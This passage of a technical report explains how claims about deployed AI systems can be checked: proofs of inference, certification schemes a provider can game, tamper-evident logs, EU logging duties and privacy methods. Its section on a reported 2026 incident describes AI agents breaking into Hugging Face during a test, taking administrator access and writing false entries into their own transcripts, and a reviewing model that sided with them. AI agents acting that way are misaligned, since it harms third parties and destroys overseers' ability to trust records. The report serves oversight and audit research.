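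To make the proof, the provider has to express the model as arithmetic. Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues explain in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) that any computation can be written as a series of additions and multiplications of whole numbers modulo a large prime p, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. Each step becomes an equation, and the proof shows that all the equations hold. For steps in a language model that are neither sums nor products, the provider shows that each pair of input and output appears in a precomputed table.

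A proof system is *sound* if a provider has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, which protects the verifier. It is *zero-knowledge* if the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement, which protects the provider. A system can have either property without the other.

### Checking a multiplication without redoing it

Language models spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that C is the product of A and B. The verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether:

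A(Br) = Cr

If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the correct product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The provider claims the product is C, which has 51 in place of 50. The verifier picks r = (3, 2) and computes Br = (27, 37), A(Br) = (101, 229) and Cr = (101, 231). A(Br) and Cr differ, so the verifier detects the error.

This false product would pass only if the second number in r were 0. If the verifier picks each number in r at random from 0 to p − 1 and does the arithmetic modulo p, any false product has at most a 1/p chance of passing. For the prime used in one of the systems below, that chance is about one in two billion. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of individual numbers, and the check takes about 50 million.

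The example shows why checking a result can take much less work than computing it, but it is not zero-knowledge, because the verifier sees all three matrices, one of which would hold the model's weights. Practical systems ask similar random questions about numbers the provider has committed to, and a zero-knowledge system also masks the replies with random values. The provider usually derives the questions from a hash of its own earlier messages, which prevents it from choosing convenient questions and lets anyone check the finished proof later.

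### Whole numbers and rounding

A proof needs one exact answer, which the rounding in ordinary models doesn't guarantee. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and a fixed rule for every rounding step.

Working with remainders could also let a dishonest provider misreport a sum. If p were 7, the sum 5 + 4 would leave a remainder of 2, and the provider could present 2 as the true sum. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, while a single sum inside a large model can exceed a billion. Solberg adds limits to the equations so that no value can wrap around like this.

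The whole-number model also behaves a little differently from the original. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, the whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Converting two Qwen3 models to whole numbers lowered their scores by at most 1.7 percentage points on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. The provider has to serve the whole-number version to customers, because a proof about that version is not evidence about the original's answers.

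In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid this replacement. Song's proofs show that each operation in the normally served model stayed within a set rounding tolerance, and they also cover random sampling. So far, the proofs require a lot of computation, with one taking 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Song has not yet proved that this version of the system is zero-knowledge.

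### What proofs cost

In 2024, the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one forward pass (one run of a text through the model) for a model with 13 billion weights. Ong and colleagues calculated that a 2,000-token reply would take about 23 days to prove and 18 days to validate. At 803 seconds per token, however, proving would take nearly 19 days.

Both proving times are far too high because they assume a separate proof for every token. A model can process a finished reply in one pass, and one proof can cover that pass. Solberg's comparison with zkLLM implies that the 803 seconds covered 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a pass through a model with seven billion weights, but only 2.4 seconds to verify the proof.

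The best results of 2026 cover much larger models:

| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the model | 7 billion | 32 billion | 401 billion |
| Proving time | 388 s for one pass | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 |
| Size of proof | 0.18 MB | 141 MB | 18.8 MB |
| Verification on a CPU | 2.4 s | 19 s | 17 s |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

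FlashProve is an open-source prototype that Anthropic announced in November 2026 in *Progress on provable inference for large language models*. Anthropic tested it on a 4-bit version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses only about 16 billion of its weights per token. Proving takes 70 to 95 times as much work as running the model, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The one-time commitment to the weights took about 39 minutes on a single processor, as 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统*.

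Proving a full batch takes nearly four minutes, so an applicant would get the answer first and the proof later. By default, a FlashProve proof checks a single token, the most probable one after a passage of up to 1,024 tokens. That could be enough for a one-word loan decision but not for the explanation that comes with it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.

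A Sable proof covers every token of the reply, where the reply stops, and the sampling, which uses a seed the provider didn't choose. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and Solberg puts the cost at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Each proof leaks a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable suits open models, whose weights are already public. An auditor with suitable hardware could rerun an open model for a fraction of that cost, so Sable mainly helps people who can't run the model themselves. Allen and colleagues note that the cryptocurrency industry often applies the label "ZK" to any short proof, so the lender should ask whether a product hides the weights.

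*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a check that requires less computation. The provider commits to all the activations from a request, which takes about six milliseconds, and then opens one randomly chosen path through the network, revealing the weights along it to the verifier. Allen and colleagues add that such checks protect against a provider who runs a different model, but not yet against one who fabricates the activations.

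Proofs could be affordable for a sample of answers, even if each proof costs 70 times as much as the answer itself. If the provider signs every answer and the auditor then picks one in 1,000 at random for proof, proving would add about 7% to 10% to the provider's computing bill. As with exact recomputation, a few dozen of these checks would probably expose a provider that had used a cheaper model for one answer in ten.

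No major provider sells proofs of inference. Ansari found none at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Amazon in September 2026, and classed the technology as roughly five to ten years from use because producing proofs for the largest models cost far too much. FlashProve, which appeared two months later, suggests that this forecast was too cautious about model size. However, FlashProve is still a prototype tested on another company's model, and few customers would pay 70 times the price for every answer.

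### Proofs of accuracy and fairness

To prove a property, the provider and auditor first agree on a formula. For accuracy, let h be the model and S a set of n cases, each consisting of an input x and a correct answer y. The provider proves that the share of wrong answers is no higher than a limit t:

(1/n) · (number of cases in S where h(x) ≠ y) ≤ t

For fairness, the formula could limit the difference between two groups' approval rates. The auditor learns whether the committed model passes, but doesn't see its weights.

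The commitment can then link the audit to daily use. The auditor certifies the fingerprint, and the provider attaches a proof of inference to each later decision, showing that the certified model made it. This is most practical for small models. Allen and colleagues describe a lending platform, Qiro, that uses a tool called EZKL to prove to investors that a specified model produced its credit scores and approval decisions. If the lender let a scorecard make its loan decisions, as some already do, proving them would take far less work than proving a language model's output.

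Providers may eventually also prove how they trained a model, though training takes far more computation than producing a single answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports about 131 seconds to prove the operations it covers for a 512-token sample on a model with 13 billion weights, not counting the time to commit to the weights.

### Passing an audit with a bad model

A valid proof of accuracy can certify a terrible model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that saves money by denying claims. An auditor wants proof that the insurer's model is accurate and sends the insurer the test cases. The insurer commits to a model only after receiving them.

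The insurer builds its training data from the test cases, including each one with the correct decision and adding slightly altered copies labelled "deny". It then trains a decision tree on this data in the normal way. Luck and colleagues prove that the resulting tree approves a claim only if it is almost identical to one of the test cases. The tree gets a perfect score in the audit but denies nearly all other claims. In their experiments, a model could pass with over 99% accuracy on the audit data and score below 30% on new cases from the same population.

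The cryptography works correctly throughout. The insurer proves a true statement about the model it committed to and keeps using that model. Proof of honest training wouldn't help, because the insurer followed the training procedure correctly but used data it had designed to mislead. A standard statistical comparison of the training data with the audit data wouldn't help either, because the insurer can add copies of the test cases until the two sets look alike. The attacks on accuracy and fairness worked even when the attacker had seen only a small part of the test.

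To fake fairness, the attacker labels the test cases at random, so both groups get similar results in the audit, and labels all other training examples by group. The model then looks fair to the auditor but decides entirely by group for everyone else. Luck and colleagues also defeat a certificate of differential privacy without knowing any audit data. They duplicate selected people's records before training, so the noise meant to hide those people is too weak.

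One study of nine published certification schemes found six at least partly vulnerable to the attacks it considered. Three don't resist the attacks. The descriptions of the other three lack detail but suggest that they use public test data, which would make them vulnerable too.

The flaw in the schemes is the assumption that success on a fixed set of cases will carry over to new ones, which holds only if the model doesn't depend on the test. The main demonstration uses decision trees, which memorise examples easily, though Luck and colleagues report successful attacks on other kinds of model. The provider of a language model could try something similar by training the model on the auditor's questions.

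They fix this by reversing the order, so that the provider commits to the model before the auditor reveals fresh cases that had no influence on the model or its training data. Luck and colleagues prove that under these conditions, a model that passes also has the certified property in the wider population, within a small, calculable error. For instance, if a model answers 950 of 1,000 fresh cases correctly, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 93.5% to 96.2%.

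Once a provider has seen much of a test set, the auditor can't safely use it again for a later model. Replacing the test set is slow for loans, because it may take years to learn whether a borrower repays. The auditor also has to draw test cases from the people who will apply. A certificate based on salaried applicants provides little evidence about how the model performs for those with irregular incomes.

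### From the committed model to the deployed system

A proof can show that an answer came from the model with a given fingerprint, but not that this is the model the provider advertises. If the model is open, anyone can check by computing the fingerprint from the published weights. If it is closed, the provider could commit to a cheap model from the start, give it an expensive model's name, and still produce a valid proof for every answer. To rule this out, an auditor would have to inspect the committed weights or get proof that they perform as the named model should.

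The proof also leaves out much of the deployed system. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) point out that existing proof systems cover only the model's computation during a single inference. The lender's assistant also looks up credit files. If the provider invented a missed payment in one, it could still prove that the model had responded correctly to the invented record. The same problem arises with a filter that replaces the model's answer afterwards, and with a hidden system prompt unless the provider commits to it as part of the input. Solberg notes that FlashProve accepts a reply that somebody has cut short, so a condition at the end of a loan offer could disappear without invalidating the proof.

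The proving software can have faults too. Anthropic's collaborators used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish that FlashProve's protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, but the code that runs the protocol has had only ordinary testing. Secure hardware can be used to verify more of the system with much less overhead, but the verifier then has to trust the hardware.

### Proofs on demand

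Besides a proof program, a real audit using zero-knowledge proofs needs somebody to choose what to prove, keep the right files and run the steps in order. Scaramuzza and colleagues built the ZKMLOps framework to organise this work. The company's staff record the purpose of the audit, the stage of the model's life it concerns, the model or data to examine, and a suitable proof system. The framework stores the files, runs the proof programs and tracks each step. In the example application, a financial risk auditor checks whether an approved model produced a particular result from approved data.

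The researchers tested the framework with two quite different proof systems, on models for tabular data and on increasingly large versions of an image classifier, MobileNet-v2. The time the framework itself added remained stable and became negligible as the proofs grew more complex. This is good evidence that one framework can manage several kinds of proof without slowing them down. The framework doesn't reduce the computation the proofs themselves require, and none of the tested models was a language model.

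Scaramuzza and colleagues also compared full proofs with cheaper methods, including secure hardware and proofs of randomly sampled answers. They conclude that full proofs are best suited to audits on demand, where an auditor needs strong evidence about particular results and the provider can't reveal its model. A regulator investigating one refused loan could ask for such a proof months after the decision. The provider could produce it only if it had kept the exact weights, the full input, the answer and the settings from that day.

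## Records of what a system did

A regulator who asks in June about a loan refused in January depends on what somebody recorded in the audit trail at the time.

The 2020 report compares audit trails with aircraft flight recorders, but the two differ in two important ways. A flight recorder takes readings at a fixed rate, so lost data leaves a visible gap, while a missing entry in an AI system's log leaves none because nobody knows in advance how many entries there should be. Official investigators also take charge of a flight recorder after a crash, whereas an AI system's log usually comes from software that the provider controls.

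### What an audit trail has to hold

To reconstruct the refusal of the €5,000 loan, an investigator would need at least these records:

| Record | What it helps the investigator find out |
|---|---|
| Time of each step | The order of events, and which versions were in force |
| Versions of the model, system prompt and filter, with sampling settings and seed | Which configuration decided, and how to rerun it |
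| The application as the system received it | Whether a figure was wrong before the model read it |
| Copies of the credit file and policy documents retrieved | Whether the system relied on correct, current information |
| Every tool call, with its details and result | What the system asked other software to do, and what came back |
| The model's draft and the final answer | Whether a filter changed the decision |
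| Who intervened, when, and what they saw | Whether a person reviewed the refusal or only clicked a button |

The version entries can be hashes that match the provider's signed manifest. The credit file has to be a copy from that day, because a link might lead to a file that the credit bureau has since corrected.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight fields for each action an AI agent takes. Separate fields record what the model proposed, what the software ran and what changed as a result. The other five cover automatic policy checks, human approval, the information the agent used, the version of its code, and who delegated the task. Separate fields make a log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for the relevant policy check returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned just the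 correct one. The researchers planted the incident themselves and compared their recorder with a plain text log, so the advantage over a mature logging product is probably smaller.

### Making changes to a log detectable

A provider could edit an ordinary log after receiving a complaint. A *hash chain* makes such edits detectable by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

cᵢ = H(cᵢ₋₁, recordᵢ)

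If the provider changes record 3, then c₃ changes, and so does every hash after it. Anyone who kept a copy of c₈ can recompute the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches their copy. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for AI agents that stores its log this way and can locate the first entry where the chain breaks.

But a provider that controls the whole log can change a record and recompute everything after it, which produces a new chain with no errors. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that this can be detected only if somebody holds an earlier hash outside the provider's control. A chain is also slow to check, because confirming one old record means working through every later entry.

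A *Merkle tree* makes checking much faster by combining hashes in pairs. Suppose a log has eight records with hashes h₁ to h₈. The provider hashes them in pairs to get h₁₂, h₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, combines those into h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and then combines these into the *root*, which it signs and publishes.

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the provider supplies three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The applicant hashes record 3 to get h₃ and then computes:

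h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the published root, this *inclusion proof* shows that the record is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of n records needs about log₂ n hashes. A log of eight records needs three hashes, and a log of 1,048,576 records (2²⁰) needs 20, which take up 640 bytes. The applicant can check the proof without seeing anyone else's records.

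A *consistency proof* shows that a log has only grown. Suppose it had six records on Monday and eight on Tuesday. The provider supplies h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈, and the auditor computes both days' roots:

Monday's root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆)

Tuesday's root = H(h₁₂₃₄, H(h₅₆, h₇₈))

If both match the roots published on those days, the first six records are the same in both versions. A provider that had altered or removed one of them could not find hashes that fit both roots. *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015) gives an example of an even shorter proof. When a log grows from four records to six, h₅₆ alone is enough because the old root is already part of the new tree.

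Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these methods by tampering with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten different positions. The hash chain detected edits and deletions at nine of them but missed the last entry, because there was no later entry to check it against. Adding Merkle trees, with a new root fixed every 100 events, detected the tampering at all ten. The complete system typically took about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes per event, which is too little to justify leaving a log unprotected.

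### Records that nobody wrote

None of this shows that a log is complete, and Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a provider's own log can't establish it. If the lender's assistant refuses three applicants but logs only two of the refusals, the log, its hashes and its signatures are identical to those it would have produced by refusing only those two and logging both. The lender's provider therefore can't use its own log to support its claim to record every decision, however well it secures the log.

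Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on a hash-chained log that an agent's controlling software kept about itself. They introduced 28 omissions and false entries. Checking the chain exposed none of them, while comparing the log with one kept outside that software exposed all 28. A method with a miss rate of about 10% could still get a perfect score in 28 independent trials, but the difference between the two methods is too large to be chance.

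One remedy is to give users receipts. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites to browsers, already does this. When someone submits a certificate, the log returns a signed promise to include it within a fixed period. Anyone who has seen that promise can later request proof that the certificate was included. IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, treats failure to provide this proof as evidence that the log is not operating correctly. The lender's provider could likewise send each applicant a signed receipt containing the hash of the decision record. If the refusal later went missing from the log, the applicant would have the signed receipt as evidence.

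A provider can still leave out a decision by never issuing a receipt for it. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes how Certificate Transparency is meant to deal with this problem. Browsers would eventually reject any certificate that doesn't appear in a log, which would force issuers to log them all. The lender could similarly make its loan software act only on decisions with a valid receipt. This would cover approvals and refusals, but not steps that no outsider sees, such as an extra search of an applicant's credit file.

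For those steps, someone other than the provider has to keep a second record. The credit bureau, for example, can log every search it receives. A search that appears only in the bureau's log suggests that the provider omitted it, and one that appears only in the provider's log suggests a false entry. Zhao recommends that standards require a named second record-keeper for every type of consequential action.

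The company that rents out the processors could also keep records of what a system did. Ansari discusses proposals for cloud companies to do this for regulators, but notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs.

### Different logs for different readers

A provider can also keep two logs that both look complete. It could show the applicant a log that includes the refusal, and show the regulator one that omits it to make the refusal rate look lower. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) calls this a *split view*. The applicant gets a valid inclusion proof, and the regulator gets valid consistency proofs. *CertLedger* (2018) explains that neither side notices because each checks its proofs against the root it received, and the two roots come from different trees.

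If the applicant and the regulator compared roots, they would find two different signed roots for the same log, which is proof of cheating. Exchanging roots this way is called *gossip*. Ordinary users are unlikely to do it, so *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* proposes that routers and other network equipment collect the roots that pass through them.

Independent witnesses can catch a split view earlier. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015), a log attaches a joint signature from a group of witnesses to each new root. A witness can refuse to sign unless a consistency proof shows that the new root extends the last one it signed. Suppose there are five witnesses, and readers accept a root only if at least four have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need eight signatures between them, so at least three witnesses would have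 to sign both.

The witnesses must be independent of the provider. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly notes that if the operator runs an append-only log itself, outsiders still have to trust the operator. Witnesses see only hashes, so their signatures are not evidence that the records are true.

A provider can instead publish its roots on a blockchain, a shared public ledger that no single company controls. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, hash chains and Merkle trees alone exposed none of ten split logs, and adding published roots exposed all ten. They estimate the cost at $2.30 per 100,000 events, assuming low transaction fees. An intruder can still rewrite anything logged since the last published root. If the system logs one event per second and publishes a root every 100 events, that is up to 100 seconds of records. The researchers consider a blockchain worthwhile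 mainly when the parties to a dispute never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. The lender and its provider could name one in their contract.

### Agents that act through other companies

If the lender's assistant also emails an applicant and asks another company's agent to confirm where the applicant works, the loan decision leaves records with the provider, the credit bureau, the email service and the other company. To connect them, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in all four sets of records. Bindschaedler and colleagues also propose that each delegated task carry the hash of the request that started it and a signed statement of what the second agent is allowed to do.

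Many developers in 2026 use tracing tools such as LangSmith and Langfuse to help find faults in their agents. These tools record prompts, tool calls and the order of steps. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the tools rely on the operator's cooperation, because the operator can alter the logs. CloudTrail, the logging service of Amazon's cloud business AWS, adds a chain of digests that exposes changes to the logs, but a customer in a dispute with AWS would have to trust AWS's own records. A website can also keep the signed requests it receives from ChatGPT Agent as evidence of what the agent requested.

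The IETF is also drafting a standard for identifying agents. The September 2026 draft requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao notes that the draft's seven minimum fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient. An agent's log could therefore meet the minimum without showing who received an applicant's credit file.

Signing a record keeps a provider from changing its account later, but the record may have been false or incomplete from the start. A record from another organization, such as a credit bureau or an email service, is stronger evidence because the provider can't edit it.

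Zhao illustrates the difference with an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The firm's policy requires a separate authorisation server to hold an approval naming the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the records of the agent, the server and the mail gateway agree. For another, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm, but the server holds no approval. That email alone refutes the firm's claim if the server's log is complete. For a third email, the server has lost its log for the relevant hour, so nobody can tell whether that email was approved as the policy requires.

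The firm's agent log also has valid signatures and an unbroken hash chain, but it lists three emails, while the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. Someone reading only the agent's log would have no reason to suspect a fourth email. Even with both logs, an auditor can't be sure that the agent sent it, because a person may have used the same account.

Zhao treats the server and the gateway as independent because different teams run them. That is reasonable if the concern is a faulty agent or a careless team, but an auditor who distrusts the whole firm would also need records from outside it, such as those from the recipients' mail servers.

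### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and what they could not determine.

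The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They concluded from these records that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They also put the main events in order and found evidence of the agents' motives, much of it in the written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues would leave such reasoning out of a log because it varies between models, raises privacy concerns and may be subject to providers' restrictions.

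The investigators had two sets of records, so they could estimate how much was missing. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the messages. Because most transcripts were incomplete, they estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the activity itself. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of several percentage points, and OpenAI supplied both sets of records.

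The investigators could make the estimate only because they had asked for more data. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR says the return visits led to significant revisions of its report.

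The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated when each action occurred and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

More seriously, the agents had created false entries in over 7% of the transcripts. Those the investigators found were small and obvious, but METR acknowledges that a sufficiently successful falsification might not show up in a transcript at all. A hash chain would not have helped, since it would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones.

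The investigators also couldn't rule out that the messages had been changed after they were written. OpenAI copied them on July 20, and it says agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored them by July 19. METR considered it unlikely that agents had materially altered the messages. If an outside witness had signed a root of the message log each day, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had changed the entries made before July 19.

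Most transcripts were very long, often millions of tokens, so the investigators delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had run about 5% of the agents in the attack. It overlooked data and sometimes sided with the agents it was reviewing. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception but weren't confident that they would have noticed it.

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says no undisclosed redaction mattered to its conclusions. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and couldn't query the main model involved. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

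The investigation is good evidence that outsiders can reconstruct a complicated incident from a company's records within days. It is much weaker evidence that the records were authentic, because OpenAI chose, exported and vouched for them. OpenAI also answered questions and supplied extra data. A regulator investigating an unwilling company would need legal power to demand the records and a copy held outside the company to compare them with.

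### Record-keeping duties in the EU

Three articles of the EU's AI Act require records from high-risk systems such as the lender's. Article 12 requires that these systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article gives a minimum list of fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. It doesn't explicitly require a lending system's log to include the system prompt or the retrieved credit file.

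The Act requires both providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. A "provider" is the company that develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a "deployer" uses the system. Article 19 covers providers (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and Article 26 covers deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). The period must suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer, although other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different one. Financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

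None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union postponed them in July 2026. They start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as credit assessment, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. A type of system lawfully in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. A company could argue that updating the model leaves the design unchanged, which would keep an old lending assistant exempt for years.

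The three articles also don't require hash chains, receipts or a second record-keeper. Technical standards may add detail, but in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging was still a final draft and its European counterpart was awaiting approval. Zhao could not read either, although the 2020 report had recommended that such standards be free to read.

Six months may also be too short for the lender's applicants. Someone refused in January might discover the error in their credit file only when another lender refuses them in September, and by then the first lender's log could be gone. Keeping the logs longer would preserve the evidence, but also the financial details of everyone else who applied.

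## Protecting user data while a system is examined

A log detailed enough to explain a refused loan also exposes the applicant's income, debts and messages to everyone who examines it. But a provider that keeps its staff away from such records has trouble answering basic questions about its own product. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* lists some of them: whether a model is drifting, whether it has hidden biases and how often it fails in real use. Privacy protections therefore make other claims about the system harder to check, and the provider's claim to protect privacy needs checking too.

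### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* adds random noise to published results to limit what they reveal about any one person. Suppose the provider published the exact number of customers who asked the assistant about missed payments last month. Someone who already knew whether each customer but one had asked could work out by subtraction whether the remaining customer had.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Let x and x′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let M be the procedure that turns a dataset into a published result. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible results:

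Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The privacy parameter ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, so a smaller ε gives more privacy. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions to this limit, which a simple count doesn't need.

One customer changes the count by at most 1, so the provider can meet the definition of differential privacy by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero, with a scale of 1/ε. If ε is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8. The published count is typically off by about 3, and it is within 6 of the truth 95% of the time. An error of 3 hardly matters for a count of 1,200 but is nearly as large as a count of 4, so differential privacy works well only for common patterns.

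If someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the applicant's chat was in the data, the published count can raise that estimate to at most 62%, since e^0.5 is about 1.65 and 1.65 / 2.65 is about 0.62. Further releases weaken the protection because their ε values add up. Ten such counts come to ε = 5, which could raise the 50% to more than 99%. A company that advertises differential privacy therefore promises very little unless it also gives ε and the number of releases.

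Even when ε is small, people can still infer things about a person. If the published figures show that the lender refuses 90% of applicants with a recent missed payment, anyone who knows that an applicant missed one can guess the outcome, and could do so even if that applicant's data had never been included. The definition also doesn't restrict who reads the raw chats, because the noise protects only the published result. The protection applies to one record at a time, so if each conversation is a record with an ε of 0.5, a customer with ten conversations may have an effective ε of 5.

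Customers who don't trust the provider could add the noise on their own devices, a method called local differential privacy. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* that this makes the results much less accurate. If 10,000 customers each added Laplace noise of scale 2 to a yes-or-no answer, the total would typically be off by about 280 instead of 3.

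### Federated learning

In *federated learning*, the raw data stay on people's devices. A server sends a model to many devices, each device trains it briefly on its own data, and the server averages the changes that the devices send back. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) describes a related technique that produces statistics instead of a trained model.

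The changes sent to the server can still reveal the data. For example, a simple model might predict the chance p that a customer will default, using one weight for income, one for debt and a constant. The outcome y is 1 if the customer defaulted and 0 otherwise. Standard training on this one customer changes each weight in proportion to (p − y) times the corresponding figure, and the constant in proportion to p − y. If the customer earns €24,000, owes €9,000 and didn't default, and p is 0.2, the changes are proportional to 4.8, 1.8 and 0.2 (counting in thousands of euros). The server can divide the first two by the third to get 24 and 9, the customer's exact income and debt. Large models and larger batches of data make this harder, but still possible in some cases.

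Phones can hide their individual changes by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. One phone adds a number and another subtracts it, so the server can compute only the sum. Cheu and colleagues warn that such schemes are vulnerable to fake participants. If all but one of the phones in a group are fake, whoever controls the fakes can subtract their contributions from the total and see the real phone's change. Some systems therefore add a little noise on each phone as well.

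Federated learning suits features that run on a phone, such as keyboard suggestions. It does little to protect the lender's applicants, because their messages have to reach the provider's servers before the assistant can answer.

### Computing on encrypted data

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a server calculate with data it can't read. The applicant would send an encrypted question, and the provider would run the model on it and return an encrypted answer that only the applicant could open.

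*Secure multi-party computation* splits the data among several parties. To split the figure for a €9,000 debt between two servers, an applicant's phone might send 5,312 to one and 3,688 to the other. (Real systems use remainders modulo a large number, so each share looks random.) Each server adds up the shares it receives from all applicants. The two sums add up to the total debt, but one server's shares don't reveal what any one person owes unless they are combined with the other's.

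Servers can add shared numbers quickly, but to multiply them they must exchange messages, and a language model multiplies billions of numbers for every token. In 2023 the research system PUMA took about five minutes to generate one token with Meta's LLaMA 7B. At that speed, a 200-token answer would take nearly 17 hours. Even a system 100 times faster would need three seconds per token. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted execution environments add less than 5% to the computation. This low overhead helps explain why working systems for language models rely on them.

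Encryption also doesn't show which model answered, and it would keep the provider from seeing where its assistant was giving bad answers.

### Clio

Anthropic's Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights, has AI models read conversations so that analysts don't have to. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process, which would work like this on the lender's chats:

1. **Extract.** A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, leaving out private details. The applicant's chat might become "asks why a loan was refused".
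2. **Cluster.** Software converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning, then groups similar answers.
3. **Describe.** A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
4. **Apply minimum sizes.** The system drops groups that come from too few conversations or too few accounts.
5. **Check.** Another model reads the summaries and removes any that still seem to contain private information.

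Analysts using Clio see only summaries and statistics about each group of conversations. Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can find patterns that no single conversation reveals. It exposed a network of accounts that used Claude to generate search-engine spam, and showed that Anthropic's safety filters were wrongly flagging requests for help with CVs. But the minimum group sizes that protect users also hide rare events. If the lender's assistant gave disastrous advice to three people, Clio would probably drop all three conversations. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't prove a behaviour is absent.

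When Anthropic also uses Clio to look for abuse, it skips the minimum sizes and the final check, and staff with special authorisation can trace the results to individual accounts. A small team may then read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. In 2024 Anthropic ran these searches on some API traffic too, although it left business customers out of its published research. A provider with this arrangement could truthfully say that its researchers see only summaries, but not that its staff do not read customers' data, which is the lender's fifth claim.

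### Research on chats that nobody can read

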